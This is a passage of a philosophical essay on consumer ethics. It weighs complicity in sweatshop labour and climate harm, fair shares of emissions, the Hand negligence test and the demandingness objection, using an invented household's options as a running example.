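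The benefit of skipping the flight is less certain. A plane with one empty seat burns almost as much fuel as a full one, so nearly all the benefit depends on the airline eventually running fewer flights, and it may first lower the fare and sell the seat to someone else. As with buying one chicken from a crate of several hundred, one household's choice will probably not change the supply, but it has a small chance of causing a large change. Skipping the flight needs only 8 percent of its average effect to be worthwhile.

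The household can't be sure whether keeping its phones longer reduces harm or increases it. Making fewer phones should prevent some emissions, but part of the 50 units is harm to workers, and miners who lose customers may end up worse off. If the lost income hurt them more than better working conditions helped them, the effect on workers would count against keeping the phones longer.

Giving up the car has the most dependable physical effect, because unburned petrol emits nothing. But of the four options worth taking, it has the least room for error. If other drivers burned half of the petrol the household stopped buying, and the rest of the averted harm shrank in proportion, giving up the car would avert 200 units of harm for a burden of 100. If they burned more than three quarters, a maximizer would let the household keep driving.

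Tracing every supplier would have to do four times as much good as it does on average to be worth the trouble. It is also the option most likely to lead the household to a brand that is no better. A maximizer would reject it anyway, so doubts about whether it makes a difference hardly matter.

If each choice had some effect, but less than the average, the household's most burdensome obligation would be the first to disappear. At a fifth of the average effect, a maximizer would still require the household to give up beef and the flight and to keep its phones longer, but would let it keep the car.

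## Complicity without making a difference

Some people who doubt that one purchase changes anything still won't buy a sweatshop shirt, because they don't want to be party to what goes on in the factory. A person is complicit when she is party to a wrong that someone else commits, whether or not her act changes the outcome. If complicity is bad in itself, a household may have a reason to give things up even when this prevents no harm.

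Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, describes garment factories in Bangladesh where people earned between 10 and 30 cents an hour, worked 14 to 18 hours a day, and often had no emergency exit. Suppose the shopper is holding a $10 shirt from one of these factories and knows how the workers live. She wants a shirt and likes the price. She has never met the factory's owner and shares no plan with him.

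### What makes someone complicit

In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing in a way that does or could help cause it. The factory's owner is more than complicit in the mistreatment, because he carries it out himself. A partner who plans and runs the factory with him is also more than complicit, and bears full responsibility.

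Lawford-Smith argues that the shopper is in neither position. Consumers help to cause sweatshops, since companies make what sells, but they have no way of making decisions as a group. A single buyer hasn't agreed on anything with the factory either, though the customers of a fashion house that sells to only a handful of very rich people might be an exception.

Benefiting from a wrong is different from contributing to it. Someone who takes an unsold shirt from the bin behind the shop benefits, but almost certainly does nothing to help the factory. Failing to prevent a wrong is also different from contributing to it. A visitor who notices that the building has no fire escape and tells nobody may fail in a positive duty to help, but her silence usually adds nothing to the wrong. The distinction can be less clear when silence encourages people. Lawford-Smith cites the example of a policeman who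 ignores a theft because the thief is his brother. The brother may steal again because he expects to be let off again.

In English and American law, an accomplice can face the same charge as the person who committed the crime. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) imagines a woman with a grudge against a bank who sees robbers inside it and a patrol car coming. She pretends to need help, the police stop for her, and the robbers get away without knowing what she did. She is an accomplice even though she and the robbers shared no plan. But she wanted the robbery to succeed, and her trick helped. The shopper, by contrast, would be glad if the factory treated its workers better, and the factory may sew just as many shirts whatever she buys.

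### Joining in

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that people can share responsibility for a wrong without making a difference to it. His book *Complicity* (2000) deals mainly with wrongs that people commit by acting together, and his best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. The raids would have been just as bad with one fewer crew, but Kutz holds each airman accountable for them because the airman took part, however little his own bombs added.

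Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, sets out Kutz's two conditions for acting jointly. Participants must have overlapping ideas of a shared goal, and each must voluntarily do something intended to contribute to it. They don't have to want the goal themselves. For example, an airman who opposes a raid but flies because he fears a dishonourable discharge still knows what the crews are trying to do and does his part.

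The shopper fails both conditions. Her goal is to own a shirt, while the company's is to sell shirts at a profit, and she doesn't buy one to help the company succeed. Katz considers two attempts to include her anyway. David Schwartz argues that making, selling and buying clothes is one collective activity, and that people who see themselves as consumers identify with it. Katz replies that someone can think of herself as a consumer without adopting the company's goals. Adrienne Martin argues that the shopper instead joins the other buyers, a group that functions to signal demand and does make a difference. But the shopper probably isn't thinking about other buyers, and she doesn't buy the shirt to help them signal demand.

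Lawford-Smith objects that Kutz's principle also spreads responsibility too widely. In one example, Manu knows that his workmates want to play rugby in the park, so he drives some picnickers off the grass by shouting, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad. On Lawford-Smith's reading of Kutz, each participant is accountable for what the others do towards the shared goal, so the workmates would be accountable for the spitting. One could drop that part of the principle and keep the rest, but the shopper would still share no goal with the factory.

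Kutz distinguishes people who act jointly from those who help with a wrong without meaning to promote it, and from the many people who cause environmental damage without coordinating. His account of the airmen therefore can't simply be extended to the shirt.

### Contributing to a wrong that would happen anyway

Katz proposes that the shopper is complicit because she contributes causally to the wrong, even if it would have happened without her. He imagines a chain store that would stop stocking slave-made dresses if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought them, when in fact a million do. One more customer makes no difference to whether the store stocks the dresses, but Katz thinks she still helps to cause it to stock them.

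He compares her to a stranger in a crowd of 10,000 who each throw a rock at a man at the same moment. All the rocks hit him, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No single rock was necessary, yet it seems absurd to conclude that none of the throwers helped to kill him. Votes work similarly. If a motion needs three votes and four people support it, the first voter can say that it would have passed without her. But her vote and two of the others were enough to pass it, and those two would not have been enough without hers. On one well-known account of causation, this makes her vote a cause.

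If only people who made a difference were complicit, someone who wanted no part in slavery could avoid complicity by buying slave-made dresses from a national chain instead of from a small trader, who might notice the lost sale. Katz's view avoids this odd result. It also explains why the customer who pays seems more involved than the person who takes a shirt from the bin.

Bazargan-Forward describes a case that is harder for Katz to explain. A villain collects donations from hundreds of criminals to hire a hitman, and raises so much that one donor's money is never spent. That donor still seems liable for the murder, though it is hard to see how unspent money helped to cause it. Bazargan-Forward argues that people can be liable for what someone does at their behest, as the murder was done at the donor's, whether or not they caused it. The shopper asked nobody to mistreat anyone, so if her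 $10 were like the unspent donation, neither Katz nor Bazargan-Forward could easily hold her liable.

Her money is more like one of the rocks, because it becomes part of the revenue that pays for the shop's next order. She also usually can't know that her purchase is surplus, for the same reason she can't with a chicken. Lawford-Smith relies on this uncertainty. If one purchase in a hundred triggers or helps to trigger a new order, a person who makes a hundred purchases should expect to contribute to an injustice about once. If the purchases are independent, the chance that at least one of them contributes is about 63 percent.

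The shopper can therefore be complicit without joining the factory's plan, but this doesn't show that she is complicit enough to make buying the shirt wrong.

### What makes complicity worse

Lepora and Goodin judge an accomplice by four factors: how bad the main wrong is (B), how responsible she is for her part in it (R), how much she contributes (C), and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose (S). R depends on whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing to a wrong. *What is complicity?*, a set of notes on their work, gives their formula:

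blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

The shopper chooses freely and knows about the factory, so R is high. S is low because she doesn't want anyone to suffer. Nearly all her blame therefore comes from the seriousness of the wrong multiplied by her small contribution.

Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, argues that a job can be exploitative even if it is the worker's best offer. A teaching assistant's contract, for example, may pay for 20 minutes' marking per essay when the work takes 40. This is Brock's reply to people who dispute that the wrong is serious because the workers chose factory jobs over worse ones and factories can help a poor country develop. Brock thinks that exposing workers to a high risk of irreversible disease is much worse than underpaying for marking, so the factory's B depends on what it does to its workers.

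Lepora and Goodin measure C by how central a person's contribution is, how close it comes to the wrong, whether anyone can undo it, how often she repeats it, whether she helped plan the wrong, and how far she and the wrongdoer respond to each other. Lawford-Smith reports that they suggest combining these factors into a weighted average from 0 to 100. A purchase is seldom central and buyers don't make the plans, but people buy clothes often and can't easily undo the effects. Lawford-Smith concludes that consumers are likely to score high.

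That conclusion is doubtful. Brock describes C as roughly the percentage of the wrong causally attributable to the contributor. Suppose a million buyers each scored 50 because they bought often and couldn't undo the effects. Together they would account for the wrong half a million times over. Several people can each bear full responsibility for a wrong they commit together, but a million people can't each have caused half of the same harm. If C is a share of the harm, the shopper's is closer to a millionth.

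A tiny contribution (C) need not mean little blame. Brock cites Lepora and Goodin's example of a postman who delivered letters for the Nazis. He contributed very little to the Holocaust, but it was so great a wrong that he might still deserve considerable blame. The wrong done at the shirt factory is much smaller, and the shopper's purchase may contribute even less to it than the postman's deliveries did to the Holocaust.

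Katz accepts that the buyer's contribution is tiny, and compares it with what she would lose by buying elsewhere. If a dress made under decent conditions is just as nice and costs the same, she should buy that one. If it costs three times as much and she is on a tight budget, buying for her daughter's first day at school, she may buy the slave-made dress. Katz is less sure about a buyer who could comfortably afford the more expensive dress. He leans towards thinking she should buy it, but admits that even a small loss to her might outweigh such a small contribution.

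Katz therefore looks for reasons to refuse that don't depend on how much a purchase contributes to the harm. A buyer who hates slavery but buys a slave-made dress damages her own integrity, and may become careless about larger wrongs. She also shows too little regard for the people who made it, which he classes as an offence rather than a clear moral wrong. The purchase is weaker evidence of disregard if she also campaigns against sweatshops. The degree of disregard also depends on how hard it is to refuse. A woman who buys a sweatshop shirt to save 50 cents shows more disregard for the workers than one who buys it because she can't afford another.

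Lawford-Smith thinks, for a similar reason, that only some buyers condone the injustice or deliberately overlook it. A purchase may suggest that the buyer doesn't mind, but she may be poor or already putting all her effort into fighting climate change. Brock is stricter about regular customers and thinks they should know that a company could take their loyalty as approval.

### Harm that a product can't do without

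Budolfson argues that the ordinary idea of complicity rules out far too many purchases. Oil companies commit serious abuses, and the haulage firms that deliver nearly everything in shops benefit from cheap fuel. If any link to a wrongdoer were a strong reason not to buy a product, hardly anyone could justify buying anything. He proposes that the reason to avoid a product is stronger the more essential the harm is to it. A harm is more essential the more the world would have to change for someone to get the same product without it.

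Budolfson thinks that buying canned vegetables or avocados need not be seriously wrong, because neither product depends on most of the harm behind it. The fertiliser and fuel used to produce a can of vegetables may do a good deal of harm, but a change in regulations could remove most of it without changing the vegetables. Criminals who commit atrocities allegedly control much of the trade in avocados eaten in North America, but farmers can grow avocados without them. It would be different if a new variety of avocado grew only when farmers watered it with human blood.

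His most useful example compares two skin creams that cause equal harm. The makers of the first painfully kill an innocent person for about every 100,000 bottles, to get an ingredient they can't get any other way. The second doesn't need that ingredient, but its factory uses more supplies and fuel, and the abuses behind those add up to the same harm per bottle. Even if one customer's choice affected nobody, most people would still think she must choose the second cream, and neither the size of the harm nor her effect on it can explain why.

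The test is harder to apply to the shirt. Cotton shirts can be made without locking workers in, so the harm looks inessential. But Budolfson also counts harm that is essential to how a particular business makes its goods. If a factory's business depends on chaining people to their machines, harm is much more essential to its shirts than to those of a factory that pays badly but still improves its workers' prospects. So the answer depends on whether we ask about shirts in general or about this company's shirts, and a shopper rarely knows enough about the company to judge its shirts.

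It is also uncomfortable to take a harm less seriously because it was easy to avoid. A seamstress who can't escape a fire is no better off because another factory could have made the same shirt safely. Budolfson answers that the blame falls mainly on people other than the shopper. He imagines a powerful man who bribes regulators, which makes the harm behind all food 25 percent worse. The man and the regulators have done something terrible, but it would be strange to conclude that everyone's lunch had become 25 percent more objectionable. This is a good reason to blame shoppers less for inessential harm, but it doesn't make what happens to the seamstress matter less.

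### Whether the last purchase counts as much as the first

If every purchase linked to wrongdoing tainted the buyer equally, the household would have as much reason to avoid the last one as the first, and it could not stop tracing suppliers just because tracing them all would avert little harm. This view can seem to follow from Kutz's principle, under which participants are accountable whatever difference they make, or from the idea of moral taint. Katz cites the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who suggests that some people want an organisation to sell its shares in wicked companies because holding them leaves a taint, even if selling them would change nothing.

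A person is either complicit or not, but some people are more complicit than others, just as some people in debt owe more than others. Katz points out that a government that permitted a company to use slaves would be more complicit than a customer who bought a dress. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, distinguishes accomplices who bear responsibility for the outcome from those who are only tainted by the wrong, which also suggests that not everyone involved is in the same position.

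The household's options show how much depends on this. Suppose that in a year it buys beef 100 times, takes one long flight, replaces one phone, fills the car 50 times, and buys 1,000 grocery items containing a suspect ingredient. Assume that harm is fairly essential to beef, because producing it requires killing cattle, and to burning petrol and jet fuel, because both release carbon dioxide. Budolfson discusses the oil companies' abuses rather than emissions, but his test seems to apply to both. The household and the weights below are invented.

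| Option | Harm averted per unit of burden | Tainted purchases avoided per unit of burden | Weight for how essential the harm is | Weighted harm averted per unit of burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop eating beef | 30 | 10 | 0.8 | 24 |
| B: drop one long flight | 12.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| C: keep phones longer | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| D: give up a suburban car | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| E: trace every ingredient and supplier | 0.25 | 12.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

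The equal-stain view counts every tainted purchase the same, so a pinch of suspect sugar matters as much as a flight across an ocean. By this count, tracing ingredients is the household's most productive effort and dropping the flight is its least productive. The household could also remove most of the stains by buying a year's sugar in one sack, which wouldn't help any cane cutters. These results are good reasons to reject the view.

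A purist might avoid them by holding that only complete freedom from complicity counts. But a household that gave up beef, the flight and the car would still be complicit through the taxes it pays for roads and snowploughs. On the purist's view, those changes would achieve nothing, so the household would have no reason to make them.

If complicity varies with contribution, the original order returns, with beef first and tracing ingredients last. One household's choices may have less than the average effect, so complicity may vary with less than the full harm, but reducing every figure by the same proportion doesn't change the order. Budolfson's weights change the order slightly, moving the car ahead of the phones. They also widen the gap between giving up the car and tracing ingredients from a factor of 16 to a factor of 96, because forced labour is seldom essential to sugar.

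The falling curve doesn't determine where to stop. Tracing suspect ingredients is justified only if the harm behind them is given more than fourfold weight. Someone might give it that weight because she thinks being party to slavery is so much worse than failing to prevent the same suffering. She could reasonably say complicity matters more than a consequentialist thinks, but she would need an argument for so large a weight, and she would still have to give up beef first.

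### Complicity that nobody can avoid

It is hard to say whose wrong a driver is party to, a problem the shirt doesn't raise. Williams (2018) observes in *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* that climate change has a great many accomplices but no clear principal. He still thinks people in rich countries are complicit in it, and that most of them can't avoid complicity while they remain active members of their societies.

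Williams draws on Immanuel Kant, whom he reads as treating actions partly as ways of upholding shared practices. When those practices are decent, doing your part supports something good. But other people's actions can change what you contribute to by doing your part. In Kant's notorious example, a murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Kant held that one must not lie even then. Williams follows Tamar Schapiro, who argues that honesty is valuable as part of good-faith dealings between people, and that an honest answer here would make the speaker complicit in the murder.

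Sometimes people have no innocent option. Williams takes an example from Lucy Allais, in which a beggar asks a richer person for money in a country that doesn't guarantee people enough to live on. The beggar may starve if she refuses, but even if she gives, he still depends on her goodwill for something he should have by right. Giving is better, but neither choice puts things right between them. Williams thinks people stand in a similar relation to those who will suffer from climate change. Even someone who cuts her emissions and joins the protests still lives by arrangements that do the damage, and so gives those arrangements what he calls moral support.

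The obvious objection is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Williams questions whether Kant held that principle, but his main reply is that the charge of complicity needn't be an accusation of guilt. He says blame, punishment, compensation and apology all fit the situation badly. People make the charge mainly against themselves, to admit that the way they live is unjust and that they ought to help change it.

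This plausibly explains why a thoughtful person might feel uneasy about the snowploughs, but it doesn't show that she does wrong by paying for them. On Lepora and Goodin's view, responsibility requires a voluntary act, and she pays her taxes because a court would otherwise make her. If that sets R at zero, both halves of the formula are zero, however bad the harm. "Moral support" is also a strange name for money that the state would take from her anyway, especially if she has campaigned for cleaner ploughs.

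Consumers are excused only for the complicity they can't avoid. Lawford-Smith suggests that if escaping complicity completely is impossible or too demanding, consumers have no duty to avoid it, only duties that follow from being complicit. But if complicity comes in degrees, a consumer who can't escape it completely may still be able to reduce it. The household's unavoidable complicity through its taxes doesn't excuse it for buying beef. Williams would agree that some people are more complicit than others, since he thinks companies extracting the last fossil fuels are more culpable than ordinary consumers.

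### Regret and repair

Regret makes sense even when a person has chosen the best option. Someone who lies to the murderer does the right thing, but Williams thinks she can still regret having to give up honesty to do it. He admits that regret over complicity can turn into hand-wringing, and thinks it has value only if people are willing to take part in change. In the snowplough case, the shopper may owe no more than to acknowledge her part and support cleaner snowploughs.

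She may owe more for the shirt. Lawford-Smith reports several proposals about what people owe when they profit from injustice. Avia Pasternak argues that those who benefit innocently should give up what they gained, and that those who knew about the injustice, wanted the benefit, or could have avoided it at reasonable cost may owe the victims more. Ole Koksvik and Gerhard Øverland think that profits that depend on people's poverty should go to those people. If a shirt made under decent conditions costs $18, she has saved $8, and on either view she might owe at least that much.

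But if she can afford to hand over $8, she could have afforded the better shirt. Repair is therefore most useful when she had no better option, or discovered the abuse only after she had paid. Brock points out that there may be no fair-trade phone to buy. In that case the shopper has no price difference to hand over, and would have to guess what the phone would have cost if its makers had protected their workers. She is also unlikely to find the person who assembled it.

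Brock's own proposal does not require finding that person. She argues that companies can exploit these workers because the workers have so little bargaining power, and that people in rich countries should help to strengthen it, for instance by supporting workers' organisations and effective governments. This would not help a woman who has already lost her health to solvents, but it could protect whoever replaces her.

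## When not harming costs as much as helping

Someone who checks her purchases, hands over what she saved on a sweatshop shirt and supports workers' organisations abroad has taken on a lot of work for a person who only meant to leave others alone. Philosophers have worried mostly about how much a duty to help could demand, and have treated not harming people as the easy part. Lichtenberg thinks it is no longer easy. Her argument goes roughly like this:

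1. People accept strict duties not to harm, but only limited duties to help, partly because they think harm is easy to avoid, whereas there is always one more person to help.
2. Many ordinary acts, such as heating a house or buying a phone, now contribute to harm to people far away.
3. Finding out which acts these are, and giving them up, can take over a person's life as thoroughly as helping strangers can.
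4. The duty not to harm can therefore demand as much as the duty to help.
5. So if the cost of complying limits one of these duties, it limits the other too, and if it doesn't limit one, it doesn't limit the other.

Some critics dispute the word "now" in the second step. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Individual Environmental Responsibility* (Voget-Kleschin, Baatz and Garcia-Portela, 2019) reports that Wouter Peeters, Derek Bell and Joanne Swaffield call it a myth that such harms are unprecedented, citing slavery and London's dirty air in the eighteenth century. They may well be right, but the argument doesn't need the word, because if smoke from Londoners' chimneys was harming their neighbours in 1750, not harming people was already harder than it looked.

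The fifth step is weaker because the first four remove only one reason for thinking the duty not to harm is stricter, that it is easy to keep. Someone could agree that avoiding harm is exhausting and still insist that people do it, on the grounds that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Lichtenberg herself accepts that people who have caused harm have an extra reason to put it right, and she thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that duties not to harm are less strict than people supposed.

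### Emma, James and $10,000

Lichtenberg uses two people to illustrate the main objection, that cost seems to matter for helping but not for harming. Helping the homeless would cost Emma $10,000, and most people think this reduces her responsibility to do it. James will lose $10,000 unless he kills his uncle, and nobody thinks this weakens his duty not to kill him.

One of her replies is that the law considers cost even in violent crimes. A person who acted under threat (duress), or to prevent something worse (necessity), may be less guilty. This reply is weaker for murder, because English law doesn't accept duress as a defence to it. She also speculates that people evolved to feel revulsion at killing someone in front of them, but not at harming strangers through a long chain of causes. That could explain why James's case feels so different from driving to work, but it could equally mean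 that people ought to feel worse about driving.

The comparison is also uneven, because James would take a life and we don't know what Emma's money would achieve. If Emma could save a drowning man only by ruining $10,000 worth of camera equipment, many people would say she must. If James would lose $10,000 unless he trod on a stranger's toe, most people would let him tread on it. So someone can have a duty to help even at a large cost, and can be allowed to do a minor harm to avoid the same cost.

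The duties to help and not to harm still differ when the stakes are equal. Emma needn't die to save a stranger, but James may not kill an innocent stranger to save himself. Cost matters for both duties, but releasing someone from the duty not to harm seems to take a greater cost. The fifth step holds if it means only that cost counts in both cases, but not if it means that the same cost always counts equally.

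Philosophers also disagree about what follows when acting morally is very burdensome. Lichtenberg reports that Robert Goodin thinks the burden only reduces how much a person is to blame, while Richard Arneson thinks it can remove the obligation but not the wrongness of the act. She considers the difference merely theoretical, because every plausible theory makes some allowance for people who fall short when morality is very demanding.

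*Distant Strangers*, Lichtenberg's later book, argues that when acting would take a great sacrifice, not acting is permissible, rather than wrong but excusable. In a review of the book, Rulli (2014) objects that opposing slavery in a slave-owning society took extraordinary character and could require great sacrifice, yet people who went along with it still acted wrongly, though some may have had a partial excuse. She says the same of people who buy factory-farmed food today because avoiding it would be a burden. Lichtenberg argues in the book that excuses are for unusual circumstances, and that offering them when nearly everyone falls short treats ordinary psychology as an illness. Rulli replies that calling an act wrong needn't mean calling anyone sick, and that it gives people something to aim at.

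If driving to work is permissible, the shopper can stop thinking about it. If it is wrong but excusable, she ought to keep looking for a way to stop, for example by checking the bus timetable again next year.

### The Hand test

Lichtenberg's most useful reply comes from negligence law. In 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for when someone is liable for failing to take a precaution:

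burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × gravity of the harm

Suppose a mooring rope costs $50 and would prevent a one-in-ten chance of $2,000 in damage. The expected damage is $200, so an owner who doesn't buy the rope is negligent, but he wouldn't be if it cost $500. The test can also explain James's case, because losing $10,000 is far less bad than his uncle's near-certain death.

Under the test, the invented household owes it to others to give up beef (option A), which has a burden of 10 and averts 300 units of harm at the average effect. It isn't negligent if it doesn't trace every ingredient and supplier (option E), which has a burden of 80 and averts 20 units.

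Lichtenberg admits that the test doesn't fit perfectly. Negligence law deals with accidents that might happen, whereas a consumer makes a tiny contribution to harm that is already happening. For beef, counting the expected effect largely solves this problem, since one household has a small chance of causing a large change in production. But if someone is complicit in a wrong she has no chance of affecting, the right-hand side of the formula is zero, and the test gives her no reason to stop.

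The test also requires more than it first seems to, because it considers precautions one at a time and sets no limit on how many a person must take. The flight, the phones and the car all pass it as well, so the household must take on 135 units of burden, exactly as under maximizing consequentialism. If the household found 1,000 further options, each with a burden of 1 and each averting 2 units of harm, it would have to take them all. This matters more for a consumer, who makes thousands of choices a year, than for a barge owner with a limited number of ropes to buy. Lichtenberg believes that a reasonable morality can't require very large sacrifices, but the Hand test alone doesn't rule them out.

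### Paying for harm instead of stopping

In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) argues that contributing to harm creates stricter duties than failing to prevent it. Someone who carelessly knocks a man into a pool must make very large sacrifices to save him, he argues, but someone who carelessly failed to warn him need not sacrifice as much. The man could tell the person who knocked him in that he would be fine if she had never been there.

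This reason is weaker when the harm would have happened anyway. Barry imagines ten people who separately tip waste into a river. Any five loads are enough to kill Sally, who lives downstream. One of the ten, Susan, knows that the others will tip theirs whatever she does. Barry thinks she may add her load if that is the only way to save two other people's lives, but that it would be wrong to do so if Sally would otherwise survive. He doesn't think avoiding the inconvenience of driving to the town dump would justify adding it.

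Suppose many people each tip in a small amount, and Susan will lose her job unless she does too. Barry thinks she might then be justified in doing so, but would still owe compensation for the harm. The shopper is in a similar position, because she would probably need a new job if she sold her car. On Barry's view, she might be allowed to keep driving but owe something to the people climate change harms.

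It is hard to say how much she would owe. Barry thinks the contributors should ideally share the compensation equally, but he isn't sure that Susan's debt would be tiny if nobody could collect from the others. Making one person owe more than an equal share may be reasonable when ten people have poisoned a river. If the same rule applied without limit to the climate, one driver could owe more than she would earn in several lifetimes, so the right to keep her car would be worth very little.

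Giving extra weight to harm that people cause makes less difference to what the household must give up, because the weight would have to be more than fourfold to add option E to the list.

### There is no fair share of forced labour

It is reasonable to ask how much carbon dioxide each person may emit, but odd to ask how many slave-made shirts each person may buy. Lichtenberg's distinction between aggregative harms and acts that are wrong in themselves explains why. Burning petrol is harmful only because so many people do it, so the reason to burn less is one of fairness. Someone might decide to do only what she could allow everyone to do. Because it would be disastrous if everyone used as much energy as the average American, she concludes that it is unfair for her to use that much. By contrast, a vegetarian who thinks killing animals is wrong would refuse meat even if nobody else ate it.

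The two kinds of reason have different implications for the last and most burdensome reductions. Fairness doesn't require a person to cut her emissions below the level that everyone could safely emit, because at that level she isn't taking more than her share. Cutting further may be generous. Forced labour has no equivalent safe level. The last suspect packet of sugar may involve exploitation as bad as the first, so the household can't cite fairness as a reason not to trace its suppliers.

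Cost might still matter, because although the forced labour is wrong in itself, the person who buys the sugar doesn't force anyone to work. Lichtenberg discusses Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who needs a job and could have one researching chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, someone else will do the work. Williams thought George had a reason to refuse because he is especially responsible for what he does himself. Lichtenberg agrees, but argues that shoppers bear less blame than George, since perhaps a few thousand people could do his job while millions buy the products of exploited workers. Factory owners and the officials who set labour standards are also more responsible than buyers.

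Lichtenberg denies that Williams's argument makes not harming more important than helping, because people can also feel responsible for what they fail to do. Someone who doesn't want to be a customer of sweatshops may equally not want to be a person who gives nothing away. If the household takes on 80 units of burden to trace sugar, it has less capacity left for giving.

### When the fair share lies below the floor

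Lichtenberg suggests that an American might cut her carbon footprint to a level that would be sustainable if everyone in the United States had the same footprint. That level depends on what total would be sustainable for the United States, and people in poorer countries might reasonably want a say in that. One advantage is that she needn't prove her own emissions hurt anyone. E-International Relations' *Let's Be Rational* considers a fair-share approach because nobody can point to a particular person or animal that one joyride makes worse off.

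If we assume for simplicity that the idea applies to all 1,700 units of the household's harm, the burden depends heavily on the size of the share.

| Household's fair share of harm | Least burdensome way to reach it | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | A, B | 30 |
| 1,000 | A, D | 110 |
| 700 | A, B, C, D | 135 |
| 690 | A, B, C, D, E | 215 |
| 600 | None | – |

With a share of 1,150, the household can keep its car. Reducing the share from 700 to 690 adds 80 units of burden, because the household can then meet it only by tracing ingredients as well. A fair share therefore doesn't guarantee a reasonable burden. The household can't get below 680, so it can't meet a share smaller than that. This could happen with real emissions too, because public services alone may use up much of a sustainable footprint.

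A household can't have a duty to meet a share that is out of reach. But if the whole duty disappeared, a stricter limit would require less than a looser one, which is hard to believe. A household with a share of 690 would have to take on 215 units of burden, while one with a share of 670 could go on eating beef and flying.

One could instead assign the floor to the government and give each household a share of whatever emissions remain. This makes it clear who can act, since the government, unlike the shopper, can buy cleaner snowploughs. But if public services use up all the sustainable emissions, each household's share is zero, and it must remove all the harm it can, including the last 20 units.

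Baatz (2016) offers a better answer in *Reply to my Critics*. People who exceed their fair share ought to cut their emissions as far as others can reasonably demand. The household would still have to give up beef, and it wouldn't have to do the impossible. But the fair share now determines only who has to make cuts, while how far they must cut depends on a judgement about how much of a burden is reasonable.

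How much people would have to give up also affects the size of their share. Voget-Kleschin and colleagues describe an argument by Baatz and Voget-Kleschin that everyone is entitled to some emissions because nobody can live a decent life without them, and it would be unreasonable to ask people to give up such a life. If seeing her father is part of a decent life for the shopper, and there is no bus, she may be entitled to drive to his village. But if everyone's entitlement depended on what a decent life requires where they live, total emissions could be too high for the climate.

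Some philosophers have tried to work out what people can reasonably demand. Bell, Swaffield and Peeters, whose work Voget-Kleschin and colleagues also describe, used interviews and an online diary to study how people make such choices. They also discussed whether it is too demanding to ask people to stop flying to see relatives. Real cases like these help because the shopper's visits to her father probably matter more than another person's shopping trips, even if both drive the same distance. Stijn Neuteleers thinks appeals to demandingness can't guide anyone without a further value, such as fairness or the personal projects that give a life meaning.

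Augustin Fragnière tried to limit climate duties by distinguishing harm concentrated on a few people from harm spread across many. *The Demandingness of Individual Climate Duties* (2021) argues that this fails even on his own assumptions, and that any good reason for limiting the duty to reduce emissions must rest on something other than this distinction.

Fair shares also leave open what a person should do when others exceed theirs. The shopper could cut her own emissions further to make up for some of the excess, but then her duty would grow whenever her neighbours behaved worse. Lichtenberg argues only that the answer, whatever it is, should be the same for emissions as for aid, where Liam Murphy has proposed limiting people's duty to their fair share.

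### Pogge's hermit

The philosopher Thomas Pogge tries to base duties to the world's poor on the duty not to harm. He argues that the governments and citizens of rich countries contribute significantly to severe poverty, for example through the rules of world trade. If so, even someone who denies any duty to help must accept a duty to stop contributing. Lichtenberg notes that Pogge based his view of human rights only on negative duties, which are duties not to harm, because he wanted it to be "widely acceptable". She suspects that these duties will become less acceptable as people realise how much they demand. A libertarian may accept a duty not to harm anyone because he thinks it means leaving people alone. He may be less willing to accept it once he learns that he also has to help reform world trade.

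Tinnevelt (2017) argues in *The Implications of Being Implicated* that critics who call Singer's principle too demanding rarely notice that theories about unjust institutions have the same problem. His main example is the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who thought that people whose ordinary acts help sustain an unjust system share a responsibility to work with others to change it. According to Tinnevelt, this could involve learning how one's acts affect distant strangers, persuading other people, monitoring governments, and creating new places for public debate. A consumer may have to do all this for clothes, food, phones and the climate.

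Withdrawing from an unjust system isn't enough. Pogge suggested that a person might honour his negative duty "through becoming a hermit or an emigrant", though he thought it more plausible to work for reform. Tinnevelt replies that withdrawal could be enough only for someone who had never helped to sustain the system. He also rejects leaving everything to governments, because they need their citizens' pressure and support. Young allowed people to choose how to meet their responsibilities, but Tinnevelt argues that this freedom doesn't settle how much a person must do.

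He finds it more promising to ask different amounts of different people. Young suggested considering a person's power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise. Tinnevelt thinks these criteria still ask too much of the wrong people. Sweatshop workers, for example, have the greatest interest in better factories but are poorly placed to bring them about.

Pogge's approach also depends on the disputed claim that global institutions cause most of the world's poverty. Tinnevelt cites Debra Satz, who doubts it. Where institutions don't cause the poverty, people in rich countries have only duties to help, which Pogge had hoped not to rely on.

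Acting together can make both kinds of duty less burdensome. According to Rulli, Lichtenberg argues in her book that people could consume less without being any worse off if others did the same, because well-being depends largely on comparison with others. Rulli objects that somebody has to organise the change, and organisers give up time with their families and may risk arrest. If morality can't require anything so demanding, nobody is obliged to begin, and people who wait for a movement to join are free riders.

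Suppose the shopper could campaign for a bus to her father's village. Campaigning would burden her by 150 units. It would have a one-in-ten chance of letting 20 households give up their cars, each averting 400 units of harm a year. The expected benefit is 800 units in the first year, so if the Hand test applied to her neighbours' driving as well as her own, she would have to campaign. She would not have to if morality required no one to sacrifice more than 135 units.

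## The demandingness objection and what counts as a demand

Someone who thinks the shopper needn't campaign for a bus, however much good it might do, probably believes that morality can't ask that much of anyone. Philosophers use this idea against consequentialism in the demandingness objection. Tim Mulgan illustrates it with a person called Affluent, who has already given a good deal to charity and now buys expensive theatre tickets instead of giving that money away too. According to Sobel in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), Mulgan takes the objection to be that consequentialism must condemn Affluent, and that this is unreasonable. The general argument is short:

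1. Consequentialism makes demand D.
2. D is unreasonable.
3. So consequentialism makes unreasonable demands.

In *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, Tanyi (2015) adds the premise that we have reason to reject a moral theory if it makes demands of this kind.

### How much consequentialism asks

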